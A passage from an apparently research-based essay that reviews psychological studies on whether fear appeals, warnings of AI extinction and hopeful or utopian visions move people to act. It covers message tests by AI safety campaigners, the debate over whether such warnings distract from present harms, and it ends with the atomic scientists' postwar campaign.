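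A 1965 experiment by Powell compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effect on attitudes was −0.52 for a threat to the listener, 0.84 for a threat to the family and 0.01 for a threat to the nation. Each figure is based on fewer than 30 people, so the result is only suggestive, but if the pattern holds, messages about threats to humanity as a whole may do little to change attitudes.

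The average of 0.29 combines what people thought, intended and did, so it doesn't measure action alone. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, so in the others the message may have worked for some other reason. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she says training people in the skills they need will probably work better in most situations.

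Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used a much stricter test. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy, so that, for example, some people received a strong threat with a good remedy and others a strong threat with a poor one. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and more efficacy helped only when the threat was high (by 0.71), as Witte's theory predicts. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only if a pilot study shows that their message raises efficacy. Six studies is a small number, though, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data.

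In a later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined the two parts of efficacy separately. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages had a larger effect when they told people that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to take it made no difference, perhaps because most people already know that they can, for example, visit a clinic. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy were no less effective than messages that didn't mention how well it works, which is hard for the theory to explain.

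Few of these experiments followed people long enough to see what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without the frightening material.

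A warning about extinction by AI already meets some of the conditions for an effective fear appeal. No outcome is more severe, and everyone is susceptible. The recommended action could also be something people do only once, such as signing a petition. It is harder to convince people that the response would work, which researchers call response efficacy. Doctors can point to decades of experience with the tetanus vaccine, but no country has tried a treaty on superintelligence. A warning that explains why such a treaty could work should do better than one that only describes the danger, but this is a guess based on research on much more familiar threats.

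### A climate experiment in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison than tetanus because, as with AI, one person can't solve the problem alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences to induce negative emotions. Others included making climate change feel closer, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, and describing the scientific consensus. A control group read a passage of literature.

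The researchers then measured four things separately. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They said whether they would share on social media the fact that eating no meat or dairy for two meals a day could cut food-related carbon emissions by 60%. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished.

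| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for climate policy | Writing to a future generation | +2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share the fact | Inducing negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | No approach did better than the control |

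Gloomy messages were by far the best way to get people to say they would share something, and they worked even on people who doubted climate change. But they appeared to reduce tree planting, as did three of the other approaches. They also seem to have lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, though not on average.

The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the most time, so the results don't establish that fear makes people share things and then give up. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as a possible explanation, since someone who has just read about a planetary disaster may see little point in planting a tree. But a participant may also stop early because she is busy. If she has set aside half an hour for the survey and spends 15 minutes on the gloomy messages, she has less time left for the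 trees than someone who spent three minutes on a literary passage.

The researchers therefore did an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the time each approach took. Some of the negative effects on planting remained. Five other approaches, including describing the scientific consensus, now seemed to increase planting, but inducing negative emotions wasn't one of them. The analysis can't fully separate the length of an approach from its content, because the researchers didn't test a long and a short version of each. A fairer test would give every group equally long texts to read, or ask for a donation, which takes money rather than time.

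The tree task has other limits. About half of the participants finished all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more. The task also always came last, so people might have felt they had already done enough by agreeing to share the fact. The data give this idea little support, since people who were willing to share also tended to plant more trees.

The gloomy messages didn't increase action that took effort, and there is weaker evidence that they reduced it. In a linked experiment, academics tried to predict the American results, and on tree planting they did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. Anyone confident that frightening people about AI will make them act, or make them despair, should probably be less sure.

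The result on sharing may carry over to AI fairly well, because passing on a warning about AI takes as little effort as passing on a fact about meat. It would help explain how a story like *AI 2027* can spread widely without prompting many readers to do anything more. The result on planting is much harder to apply to AI. The participants knew that their effort would plant a tree, and everyone understands why planting a tree is useful. No equally simple task reduces the risk from superintelligence by a small, certain amount.

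### Testing warnings about AI

For about a decade, wealthy donors worried about extinction by AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they have recently turned to the public, partly through social media videos. Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap" that such videos could close. This approach assumes that people who hear about the danger will care and act.

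Reading about AI's risks changes people's opinions of AI. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and gave others one on its risks. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The researchers analyzed answers from about 3,000 people. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale from negative to positive. The article on benefits raised them by 0.4 points.

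The article on risks also lowered support for developing AI by about 0.7 points, but it raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.2. People can evidently become much more pessimistic about AI without becoming much more supportive of regulating it. The article described harms like surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of extinction scenarios. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its members may have been less patient on average than the readers who remained.

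Noah Wilson, an advocate, ran a pilot study on catastrophic risks. After spending an average of three minutes on educational material, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked them to judge how their own views had changed, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its author hopes for.

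The most detailed comparison of warnings is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

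Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected the messages on inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration. In the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

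Making people pick the most and least compelling messages is useful because many would otherwise rate every message highly, but it only ranks the messages. A participant had to make these choices whether all 18 messages would have persuaded her to sign a petition or none would have. The results therefore can't show how many people a message about extinction would move to act, and nobody in the test had to sign or write anything.

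Three messages are also few for a theme as broad as existential risk. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people chose that theme's messages as the best about as often as the worst. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, especially if they had told people what would prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues tried several styles and found that theme mattered more than style, but they acknowledge that they could test only a tiny share of the possible messages.

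The team also had a practical purpose. Two members work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, and the others work at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The summary of the work in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that mobilising people around everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", a claim the message test didn't cover. But the team takes extinction seriously and says that early warnings of mortal danger moved its own members to act, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to come last.

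Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for this result is less well supported than the result. They argue that people reject reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs when reminded of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals, using 89 studies of messages that explicitly mentioned death, and found no support for any of the three. Those messages were about health and safety rather than the end of humanity, but the studies are the nearest evidence available. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their explanation directly on AI.

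Their third idea has more support. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also looked at internet searches, which are at least a form of action. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when the news widely covered a Californian teenager's suicide and its connection with a chatbot.

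Lack of concern doesn't seem to be why warnings of extinction do badly at moving people to act. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but they rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when asked about important problems. People can be sincerely concerned about a problem and still not act on it because they have other concerns.

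Even the successful themes may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs could do better than the others in a comparison and still lead readers to retrain rather than contact their representative, which would be a sensible response to the danger but wouldn't produce any regulation.

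People do turn out for local disputes about data centres. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by an AI safety advocate, some town meetings have had to move outdoors because so many people came, and turnout at the largest AI safety protest compares poorly with what one such dispute can draw in a small town. The advocate takes this as evidence against beginning with extinction. But people's belief that they can affect the outcome could explain the difference just as well, because a town council can refuse a building permit next month and its members have to face their neighbours.

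Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same laws against more dangerous systems. The team admits that such campaigns might stop at parental controls. Soares objects that measures against deepfakes would do little to stop superintelligence, and his objection applies here too. The best theme for a campaign therefore depends on which law the campaigners want, and they can't settle that by testing messages.

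### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think these warnings do harm even if they persuade people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out but said that exaggerated fears of them must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

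It is reasonable to object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms. News coverage, foundation budgets and parliamentary time are limited, so if extinction takes up more of them, other problems get less. Those could include biased systems that refuse people loans. Someone refused a loan this way can prove that she was harmed, but nobody can prove that a future catastrophe would have happened. AI companies may also prefer to discuss distant dangers because rules about those cost them less today. And if the people who decide which risks matter most live in rich countries, they may overlook people elsewhere who already suffer from disinformation.

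*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants, that tested part of this charge. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

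Participants then judged how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely these are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. This table gives the difference:

| Judgement about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
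|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

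A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant, and the researchers adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what we'd expect if the charge were true, although only one of the six is significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just missed significance. It was probably chance, because it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines about extinction did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

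In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. This may be partly because of the rating scale, since someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 has only two points left for extinction.

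These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. Rating scales also let people be concerned about everything at once, because rating one danger highly doesn't lower the score they can give another. The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is most plausible when time or money given to one danger is no longer available for others. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends eight on superintelligence, it has only two left for everything else, even if all its members are very worried about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study funding, news coverage or lawmakers' time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of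 long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

What institutions have done since 2023 gives little support to the charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings that had provoked a *Nature* editorial, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The British government's summit that November concentrated on catastrophic risks, but its organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with other risks.

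Narayanan has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He had worried that individuals would lose interest in present harms and that campaigners against those harms would lose influence. He now thinks neither happened, and that the two groups of campaigners have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

A few examples can't rule out that present harms would have received even more money and attention without the talk of extinction. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and front pages before and after a burst of warnings, and estimate what the later ones would have covered without the warnings. Biased algorithms might have received some of that money and attention, but some would surely have gone to subjects unrelated to AI.

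## Whether pictures of a good future move people or make them complacent

Amodei thinks fear doesn't motivate people enough and that they also need a good outcome to rally around. But people might enjoy imagining that outcome and then do nothing about it, which is what Levitas meant by compensation. Psychologists have found some evidence for both ideas. They first studied people's hopes for their own lives and later their hopes for society, mostly about climate change. The experiment closest to AI used a utopia full of robots.

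### Fantasies and expectations

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting a good outcome from fantasising about it. A graduate expects to find a job if she thinks she probably will. She fantasises about one if she enjoys picturing her first day in the new office, however likely she thinks she is to get the job.

In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) studied graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students about to take an exam, and patients about to have a hip replaced. They measured effort and success weeks or months later. People with positive expectations tried harder and did better, while people with positive fantasies tried less hard and did worse.

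The researchers didn't choose who fantasised, so the fantasies may not have caused the failures. A graduate who is too tired to write applications might daydream instead. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* reports experiments that avoid this problem by inducing the fantasies. People who had a positive fantasy then had less energy, on both physiological and behavioural measures, than people who had a negative or neutral fantasy or who questioned the future they wanted. The usual explanation is that people who have already enjoyed success in imagination feel less need to work for it.

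Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, which means picturing the desired future first and then the present obstacles. The graduate would picture the new office and then remember that she hasn't finished her CV. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* describes a test with 63 students who were considering vocational training. Some pictured the benefits of the training and then what might prevent them from getting those benefits. Others pictured only the benefits or only the obstacles. Students who did the contrasting became willing to invest in the training if they thought they would succeed. In the other groups, willingness depended less on how likely students thought they were to succeed.

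Mental contrasting can raise or lower commitment to a goal. *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001) reports four experiments in which it made people strongly committed if they expected to reach the goal and weakly committed if they didn't. People who only fantasised, or only thought about the present, were moderately committed either way. Sevincer, Busatta and Oettingen (2014) consider this effect of mental contrasting an advantage, because people stop wasting time and money on futures they can't reach.

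This could be a problem for someone who writes a hopeful story about AI and is honest about the obstacles. A reader of *AI 2040* might picture the cured diseases and then remember how little the United States and China trust each other. The contrast should make her more committed if she thinks the two countries could still sign a treaty, but if she thinks they never will, it may leave her less committed than if she had just enjoyed the story. The writer therefore has to describe the obstacles and also convince her that people can overcome them.

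People can also use the method on a future they fear. The second study in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* involved 158 pupils from the former East Berlin. Some imagined suffering from an influx of immigrants and then thought about aspects of real life that made this less likely. Those with favourable expectations became more tolerant and more willing to help immigrants integrate. Someone who dreads AI could picture a disaster and then the safeguards against it, though this would help only if she found the safeguards convincing.

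These studies mostly concerned goals people could reach by their own efforts. The graduate can send another application, but a reader who wants a world without disease has no equally obvious next step.

### Imagining an ideal society

People might respond differently to a utopia because it is a hope for everyone, not only for themselves. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues build on 2018 experiments in which people became more willing to work for social change after imagining their own ideal society.

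In one of the 2018 experiments, 201 Americans took part online for a small payment. About three-quarters of them spent a few minutes describing their ideal society, and the rest went straight to the questions. The first row of the table covers activities such as volunteering, donating money, and talking to friends about the need for change, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined a utopia | Did not | Difference in standard deviations |
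|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act for change | 4.76 | 4.34 | +0.34 |
| Satisfaction with society | 2.61 | 3.18 | −0.45 |
| Belief that society is fair | 3.15 | 3.75 | −0.50 |
| Appeal of escapism | 4.34 | 4.24 | +0.09 |

Only the first three differences were significant. In Levitas's terms, imagining a utopia prompted change and criticism but not compensation. An effect of 0.34 means a typical person who imagined a utopia was more willing to act than about 63% of those who didn't.

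To check whether thinking about society in any way would have had this effect, the researchers asked some of the 197 people in their next experiment to describe the society they lived in, or an ordinary day in their lives. People who described a utopia were again more willing to act and less satisfied. But people who described present society first and a utopia second were no more willing to act than people who hadn't imagined a utopia. This fits Oettingen's theory, since someone who pictures the ideal first may then see the present as an obstacle to it, while someone who pictures the ideal last can simply enjoy it.

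Another result doesn't fit Oettingen's theory. People who described only a utopia, which she would call indulging in a fantasy, were as willing to act as people who described a utopia and then the present. The researchers suggest that people asked to describe an ideal society compare it with their own without being told to. This seems plausible, because it is hard to describe a city without homelessness and not think of the homeless people in your own. The experiment may also have been too small to show a difference, since each of its five groups had only about 40 people.

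Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *What could be?*, Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2025) used data from four experiments with 1,078 Americans and Canadians recruited online. Some participants imagined that people had solved a problem such as economic inequality, climate change or gun regulation, while others did a comparison task such as thinking about the present. Imagining the better future had few significant effects. One experiment also tested mental contrasting, with no more success.

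The researchers then looked more closely at the 509 people who had imagined the better future. About 72% rated their own future as desirable, good for society, fairly original and possible, and their willingness to act averaged 4.31 out of 7. Another 22% were lukewarm about theirs and averaged 3.45, while the 6% who described something closer to a dystopia averaged 3.26. This doesn't prove that an attractive utopia makes people act, since people already committed to the cause may have found it easier to imagine one. But it could help explain the weak results, because some people in the utopian groups never had a utopia in mind.

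Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bird and others in which imagining a utopia made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but no more active. This looks like compensation, though less exhaustion might still help campaigners who have to keep going for years. The experiment didn't follow participants long enough to show this.

In *Imagining a Positive Future* (2024), 301 people answered questions about climate change and 489 about economic equality. Those who imagined a future in which the problem was solved felt more hope, and people who felt more hope were more supportive of collective action. The researchers also varied whether the future was two years or several decades away. Hope for the near future depended more on whether people thought the goal was possible, and hope for the distant future more on whether they found it desirable. If this holds for AI,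 looking achievable would matter more for a story set in 2029, and looking attractive would matter more for one set in 2070.

### A green city and a city of robots

In most of these experiments, people could imagine whatever they liked. Fernando and colleagues instead asked people to imagine life in one of two future cities. The first had clean energy, no pollution, plenty of plants and animals, and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". In the second, immense energy sources, advanced computers and robots satisfied almost every human need and desire, and everyone was rich. The second city resembles many hopeful descriptions of AI, and the yearly dividend in *AI 2040* would fit there.

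The first experiment had 124 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. On average, people who imagined either city were no more motivated to change society than people who described an ordinary day. But among those who imagined the green city, people who liked it more were more motivated and more likely to give some of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Among those who imagined the city of robots, liking it more was not significantly linked to motivation or giving.

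The researchers randomly assigned which city each person imagined, but they couldn't control who liked it, which weakens this comparison. Someone who loves the green city is probably an environmentalist already and might have given to the Sierra Club anyway. People who liked the robots had no matching charity to give to, since the other choices were a public broadcaster, the Salvation Army and a cancer charity.

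The second experiment, with 288 people from the same website, provides better evidence. People who imagined the green city were more willing to do things like sign an environmental petition than people who imagined the city of robots or no city at all. This difference can't be due to who liked the city, because it compares whole groups. But environmental petitions are an odd way to measure enthusiasm for robots. Fernando and colleagues also asked how hard people tried to improve the economy and their own quality of life, and the city of robots didn't raise either. They concede that other measures might have suited that city better, such as donations to groups that promote space exploration or cultured meat.

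The researchers attribute the difference to participative efficacy. People who imagined the green city agreed more with statements such as "Ordinary people can help realize this version of society". Those who agreed more also said they tried harder to protect the environment, especially if they liked the city. For specific plans, such as signing a petition, the researchers didn't find the pattern they had predicted.

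People might feel this way because anyone can cycle to work or vote for a bus lane, but few can help to design a robot. Earlier research also found that people expect technology to keep advancing and the environment to get worse if current trends continue. The green city therefore seems to need their help, unlike the city of robots, which seems to be on its way already.

If Fernando and colleagues are right, many hopeful stories about AI have the same problem. Amodei's hopes for democracy may prompt more action than his medical predictions because they give readers more to do. A writer could also give ordinary people a role in curing diseases. For example, clinical trials need volunteers, and patients can press hospitals to share data with researchers.

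People also rated the city of robots as less warm and friendly than their own ordinary lives. Fernando and colleagues cite a study by Hornsey and others, who asked people in several countries how much health, freedom, technological progress and so on an ideal world would have. The typical answer was 70 to 80% of the maximum, so an author who promises unlimited amounts of all these things may be offering more than most readers want.

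These experiments took place before ChatGPT came out. More than a billion people now use AI, which could make them feel more involved in its future. It could also make them feel less involved, because using a company's product doesn't give them a say in how the company develops it.

### Belonging to a movement

Believing that ordinary people can help may also be less important than having a group to join. *From imagination to activism* (Bleh, Masson and colleagues, 2024) studied a 2019 climate camp in Germany, where about 1,000 people spent roughly a week going to workshops and trying to live as they would in a just and sustainable society. The researchers surveyed 169 of them before and after the camp, and 97 before it and again five months later.

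They asked how clearly people could picture such a society and whether they would make personal sacrifices, such as breaking the law and accepting the consequences. People whose picture became clearer during the camp were hardly more likely to become more willing to make these sacrifices (the correlation was 0.03). But they tended to identify more strongly with the climate movement and to have more faith in what it could achieve, and people who changed in these ways did become more willing. When the researchers considered both changes together, only identification with the movement had a clear effect.

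In a second study, at an online conference, Bleh and colleagues also measured participative efficacy and found that it had no relevant effect. This counts against Fernando and colleagues' explanation, though the two teams studied very different people. The campers were already activists, and on an 11-point scale from left to right they placed themselves at 1.8 on average, compared with a German average of 5.4. Casual readers may first need to be convinced that people like them can make a difference.

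Someone who reads a hopeful essay about AI alone usually doesn't come away with a movement to join or a reason to think one would succeed. If Bleh and colleagues are right, an invitation to a meeting might do more to get that reader to act than more reading about the future.

### Utopia and dystopia side by side

*The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared imagining a good future with imagining a bad one. All the participants were Americans who believed that people are at least partly responsible for climate change. Some imagined a future in which people had dealt with climate change, and others imagined one in which they hadn't. Each participant chose three of ten pictures that fit the future they were imagining, such as a thriving or a dying coral reef, and then wrote about that future for at least three minutes. They then rated their hope, fear,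 and intentions to take actions such as protesting, voting, donating or using less energy.

In the first experiment, with 413 people, intentions averaged 4.01 out of 7 after people imagined the utopia, 3.80 after they imagined the dystopia, and 3.63 among those who hadn't imagined anything. Only the utopia had a significant effect overall.

For the second experiment, with 440 people, the researchers added a group who thought about the present state of the climate:

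| | Utopia | Dystopia | The present | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 3.74 | 2.79 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Fear | 3.39 | 4.40 | 4.22 | 3.43 |
| Intentions to act | 3.62 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 3.35 |

This time the utopia had no significant overall effect. Daysh and colleagues explain that it raised hope but lowered fear. Both hopeful and frightened people intended to do more, so the two effects cancelled out.

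However, the averages in the table make it doubtful that imagining the utopia calmed anyone. People who imagined it were about as afraid as people who had done no task, and less afraid only than those who had thought about climate change as a problem, now or in the future. So imagining the utopia may simply not have frightened people. Imagining the dystopia led to almost the same intentions as thinking about the present, perhaps because these participants already thought the present was bad.

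Hope and fear may also not have caused the change in people's intentions. The researchers chose which future each person imagined, but they couldn't control who felt hopeful or afraid. People who care a lot about the climate are probably both more afraid and more willing to protest, so fear and intentions would be linked even if frightening people had no effect.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to AI. Thinking about today's climate frightened people, but someone who thinks about today's AI may remember a chatbot that helped her with a cover letter. A dystopia might therefore add more fear about AI than it did about the climate, and a utopia might change her feelings less. People also have a clearer idea of how to help with climate change than of how to influence AI.

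### Reading about someone else's utopia

Most participants in these experiments wrote their own utopias, and people rarely dispute their own ideas. Readers of essays about AI may be more likely to object, because someone else wrote the utopia, often the head of a company that would profit from it.

Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, gave 382 Americans a short blog post. One version described a bright future in 2040, in which burning fossil fuels was illegal and animals had legal protections. Another described a dark future with more heat, floods and disease. A third described both futures, the dark one first, and a control group read about handwashing.

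None of the posts significantly changed what people intended to do about climate change in the next 12 months. Intentions averaged 4.20 out of 7 after the dark post, 3.78 after the bright one, 3.68 after both together and 3.65 after the advice on hand-washing. If anything, the dark post raised intentions the most (p = 0.07).

The bright post didn't significantly raise hope overall. Its readers averaged 3.99 on hope, against 3.55 for readers of the hand-washing post. It did raise hope among people who already had above-average confidence that citizens could tackle climate change together. The post didn't make readers any better at imagining a good future, so hopeful stories about AI will probably need to be longer than a blog post to close the imagination gap.

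Some readers argued with the bright post in their heads, which psychologists call counterarguing. The bright post scored 3.57 on this measure, compared with 2.86 for the hand-washing post. The comparison isn't very fair, since hardly anyone objects to washing their hands. The bright post also didn't provoke significantly more counterarguing than the dark one.

But the disagreement depended on what readers already believed. The bright post led to more counterarguing among people with little faith in the government or in collective action, and people who argued more intended to do less. Troy and colleagues estimated that this extra counterarguing lowered intentions by 0.16 points for people whose faith in collective action was one standard deviation below average. They found no such loss for people one standard deviation above average. The effect is small, but it means a hopeful message can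 be least effective with the people who most need persuading.

The same could easily happen with AI. A reader who distrusts both governments and technology companies may see a promise that AI will cure every disease and wonder who will own the cures. Detail could make this worse, since each new law or institution in a utopia is one more thing to object to. Karnofsky's respondents, who liked single improvements much better than whole utopias, may have reacted similarly.

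Some psychologists hope to get the benefits of both kinds of story by combining them. *Expanding the Horizon of Possibility*, a theoretical paper, suggests that imagining a dystopia weakens people's belief in the existing order, and that imagining a utopia then helps them think of a replacement. Troy and colleagues' combined post, a simple test of this idea, frightened people about as much as the dark post did but left them no more hopeful than the post about hand-washing. Putting the bright future first, as in Oettingen's mental contrasting, might work better, but Troy and colleagues didn't try that order.

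### Signs of complacency

Research on donations gives the clearest sign that a hopeful picture can reduce effort. Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013), in *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*, had people fantasise that a crisis was over, such as a shortage of pain medication in Sierra Leone or the risk of flooding after Hurricane Irene. In three studies, people who did this were less likely to agree to give a relatively large amount of money, effort or time, but no less likely to give a small amount.

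If that applies to AI, a cheerful video about AI curing cancer wouldn't stop anyone from signing a petition for more medical research, but it might stop someone from volunteering every weekend. In the climate study of 63 countries, gloomy messages also got people to do something easy but not something tedious. It seems hard to get people to do demanding things with either kind of picture.

The donation studies seem to contradict the 2018 experiments, in which imagining a utopia made people more willing to volunteer and give money. One possible reason is that the 2018 participants only rated how much they wanted to do these things, and nobody then asked them for a large donation. The tasks also differed. Describing an ideal society may make people notice what is wrong with their own, but imagining that the medicine has already arrived in Sierra Leone can briefly make the problem seem solved.

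Another concern is that optimistic people may not take dangers seriously. In *Too positive to act?*, Scarci, Mula and colleagues surveyed 168 Italians about the threat of a third world war, and then 283 about both war and climate change. They measured "positivity", a lasting tendency to feel good about oneself, one's life and the future. More positive people tended to see the threats as more distant, meaning less likely, further in the future or less likely to affect them personally. People who saw the threats as more distant intended to do less about them.

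The surveys don't establish that positive people do less, because none of the correlations between positivity and intentions was significant. They were −0.12 for war in the first survey, and −0.09 for war and −0.01 for climate change in the second. Scarci and colleagues measured positivity as a trait, so their surveys can't show what happens when someone reads about a utopia. Some people may also consider a world war unlikely because they have thought about it carefully, rather than because they are complacent.

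Troy and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2016 study by Hornsey and Fielding, in which people intended to do more about climate change after a pessimistic message than after an optimistic one. Other studies that Troy and colleagues review found that either kind of message had little effect, or that hope and fear both help.

### Expecting AI to solve the problem

None of these experiments measured what people do when they expect AI to solve a problem for them. Oettingen and Mayer found that people with positive expectations tried harder, but this may not hold for expectations about AI. A graduate who is confident of finding a job has a reason to try, because she knows she has to apply for it. Someone who expects AI to cure a disease is relying on other people's work, so she may see less need to act herself.

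Suppose a charity wants to raise money for clinical trials. If AI has a 90% chance of producing a cure by 2040 whether or not anyone donates, the donations achieve nothing, however good the cure would be. If the donations would together raise the chance from 40% to 60%, a cure is less likely than in the first case, but people have a good reason to donate. An author who wants readers to act should therefore write less about how likely the good future is and more about how much it depends on what readers do.

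Researchers could test this by telling one group that AI will probably cure a disease within ten years, and telling a second group the same thing but adding that the cure depends on enough people volunteering for trials. A third group would read nothing about AI. The researchers would then ask everyone for $100, because Kappes and colleagues' results suggest that a request for $1 might not reveal any complacency.

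Doing less can be sensible. If AI will speed up the search for new drugs, a donor could reasonably move her money from a 30-year research programme to mosquito nets, which save lives now. That would be complacent only if she were wrong about AI, or if the research programme would have helped make a cure possible.

The mistake would be most serious if people relied on AI to make AI safe. Developers hope to use AI systems to help check other AI systems, and this may work. But if voters and politicians hear about the plan and conclude that the problem is solved, they may stop asking for the tests and inspections that would show whether the plan works.

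## What people, companies and governments did with these stories

Psychologists usually measure what people intend to do a few minutes after reading something. Historical cases involve bigger decisions and much longer periods, but they have no control group, and someone who acted after hearing a frightening story may have had other reasons. The best evidence of their motives is usually a private document from the time.

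### The atomic scientists' campaign of fear

After the Second World War, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to frighten the American public into demanding international control of atomic energy. A 1946 US government report, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, proposed such control. In November 1945, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*, scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wrote that atomic power could make life "immensely better" or destroy it entirely. In public, though, the campaigners mostly emphasized the destruction.

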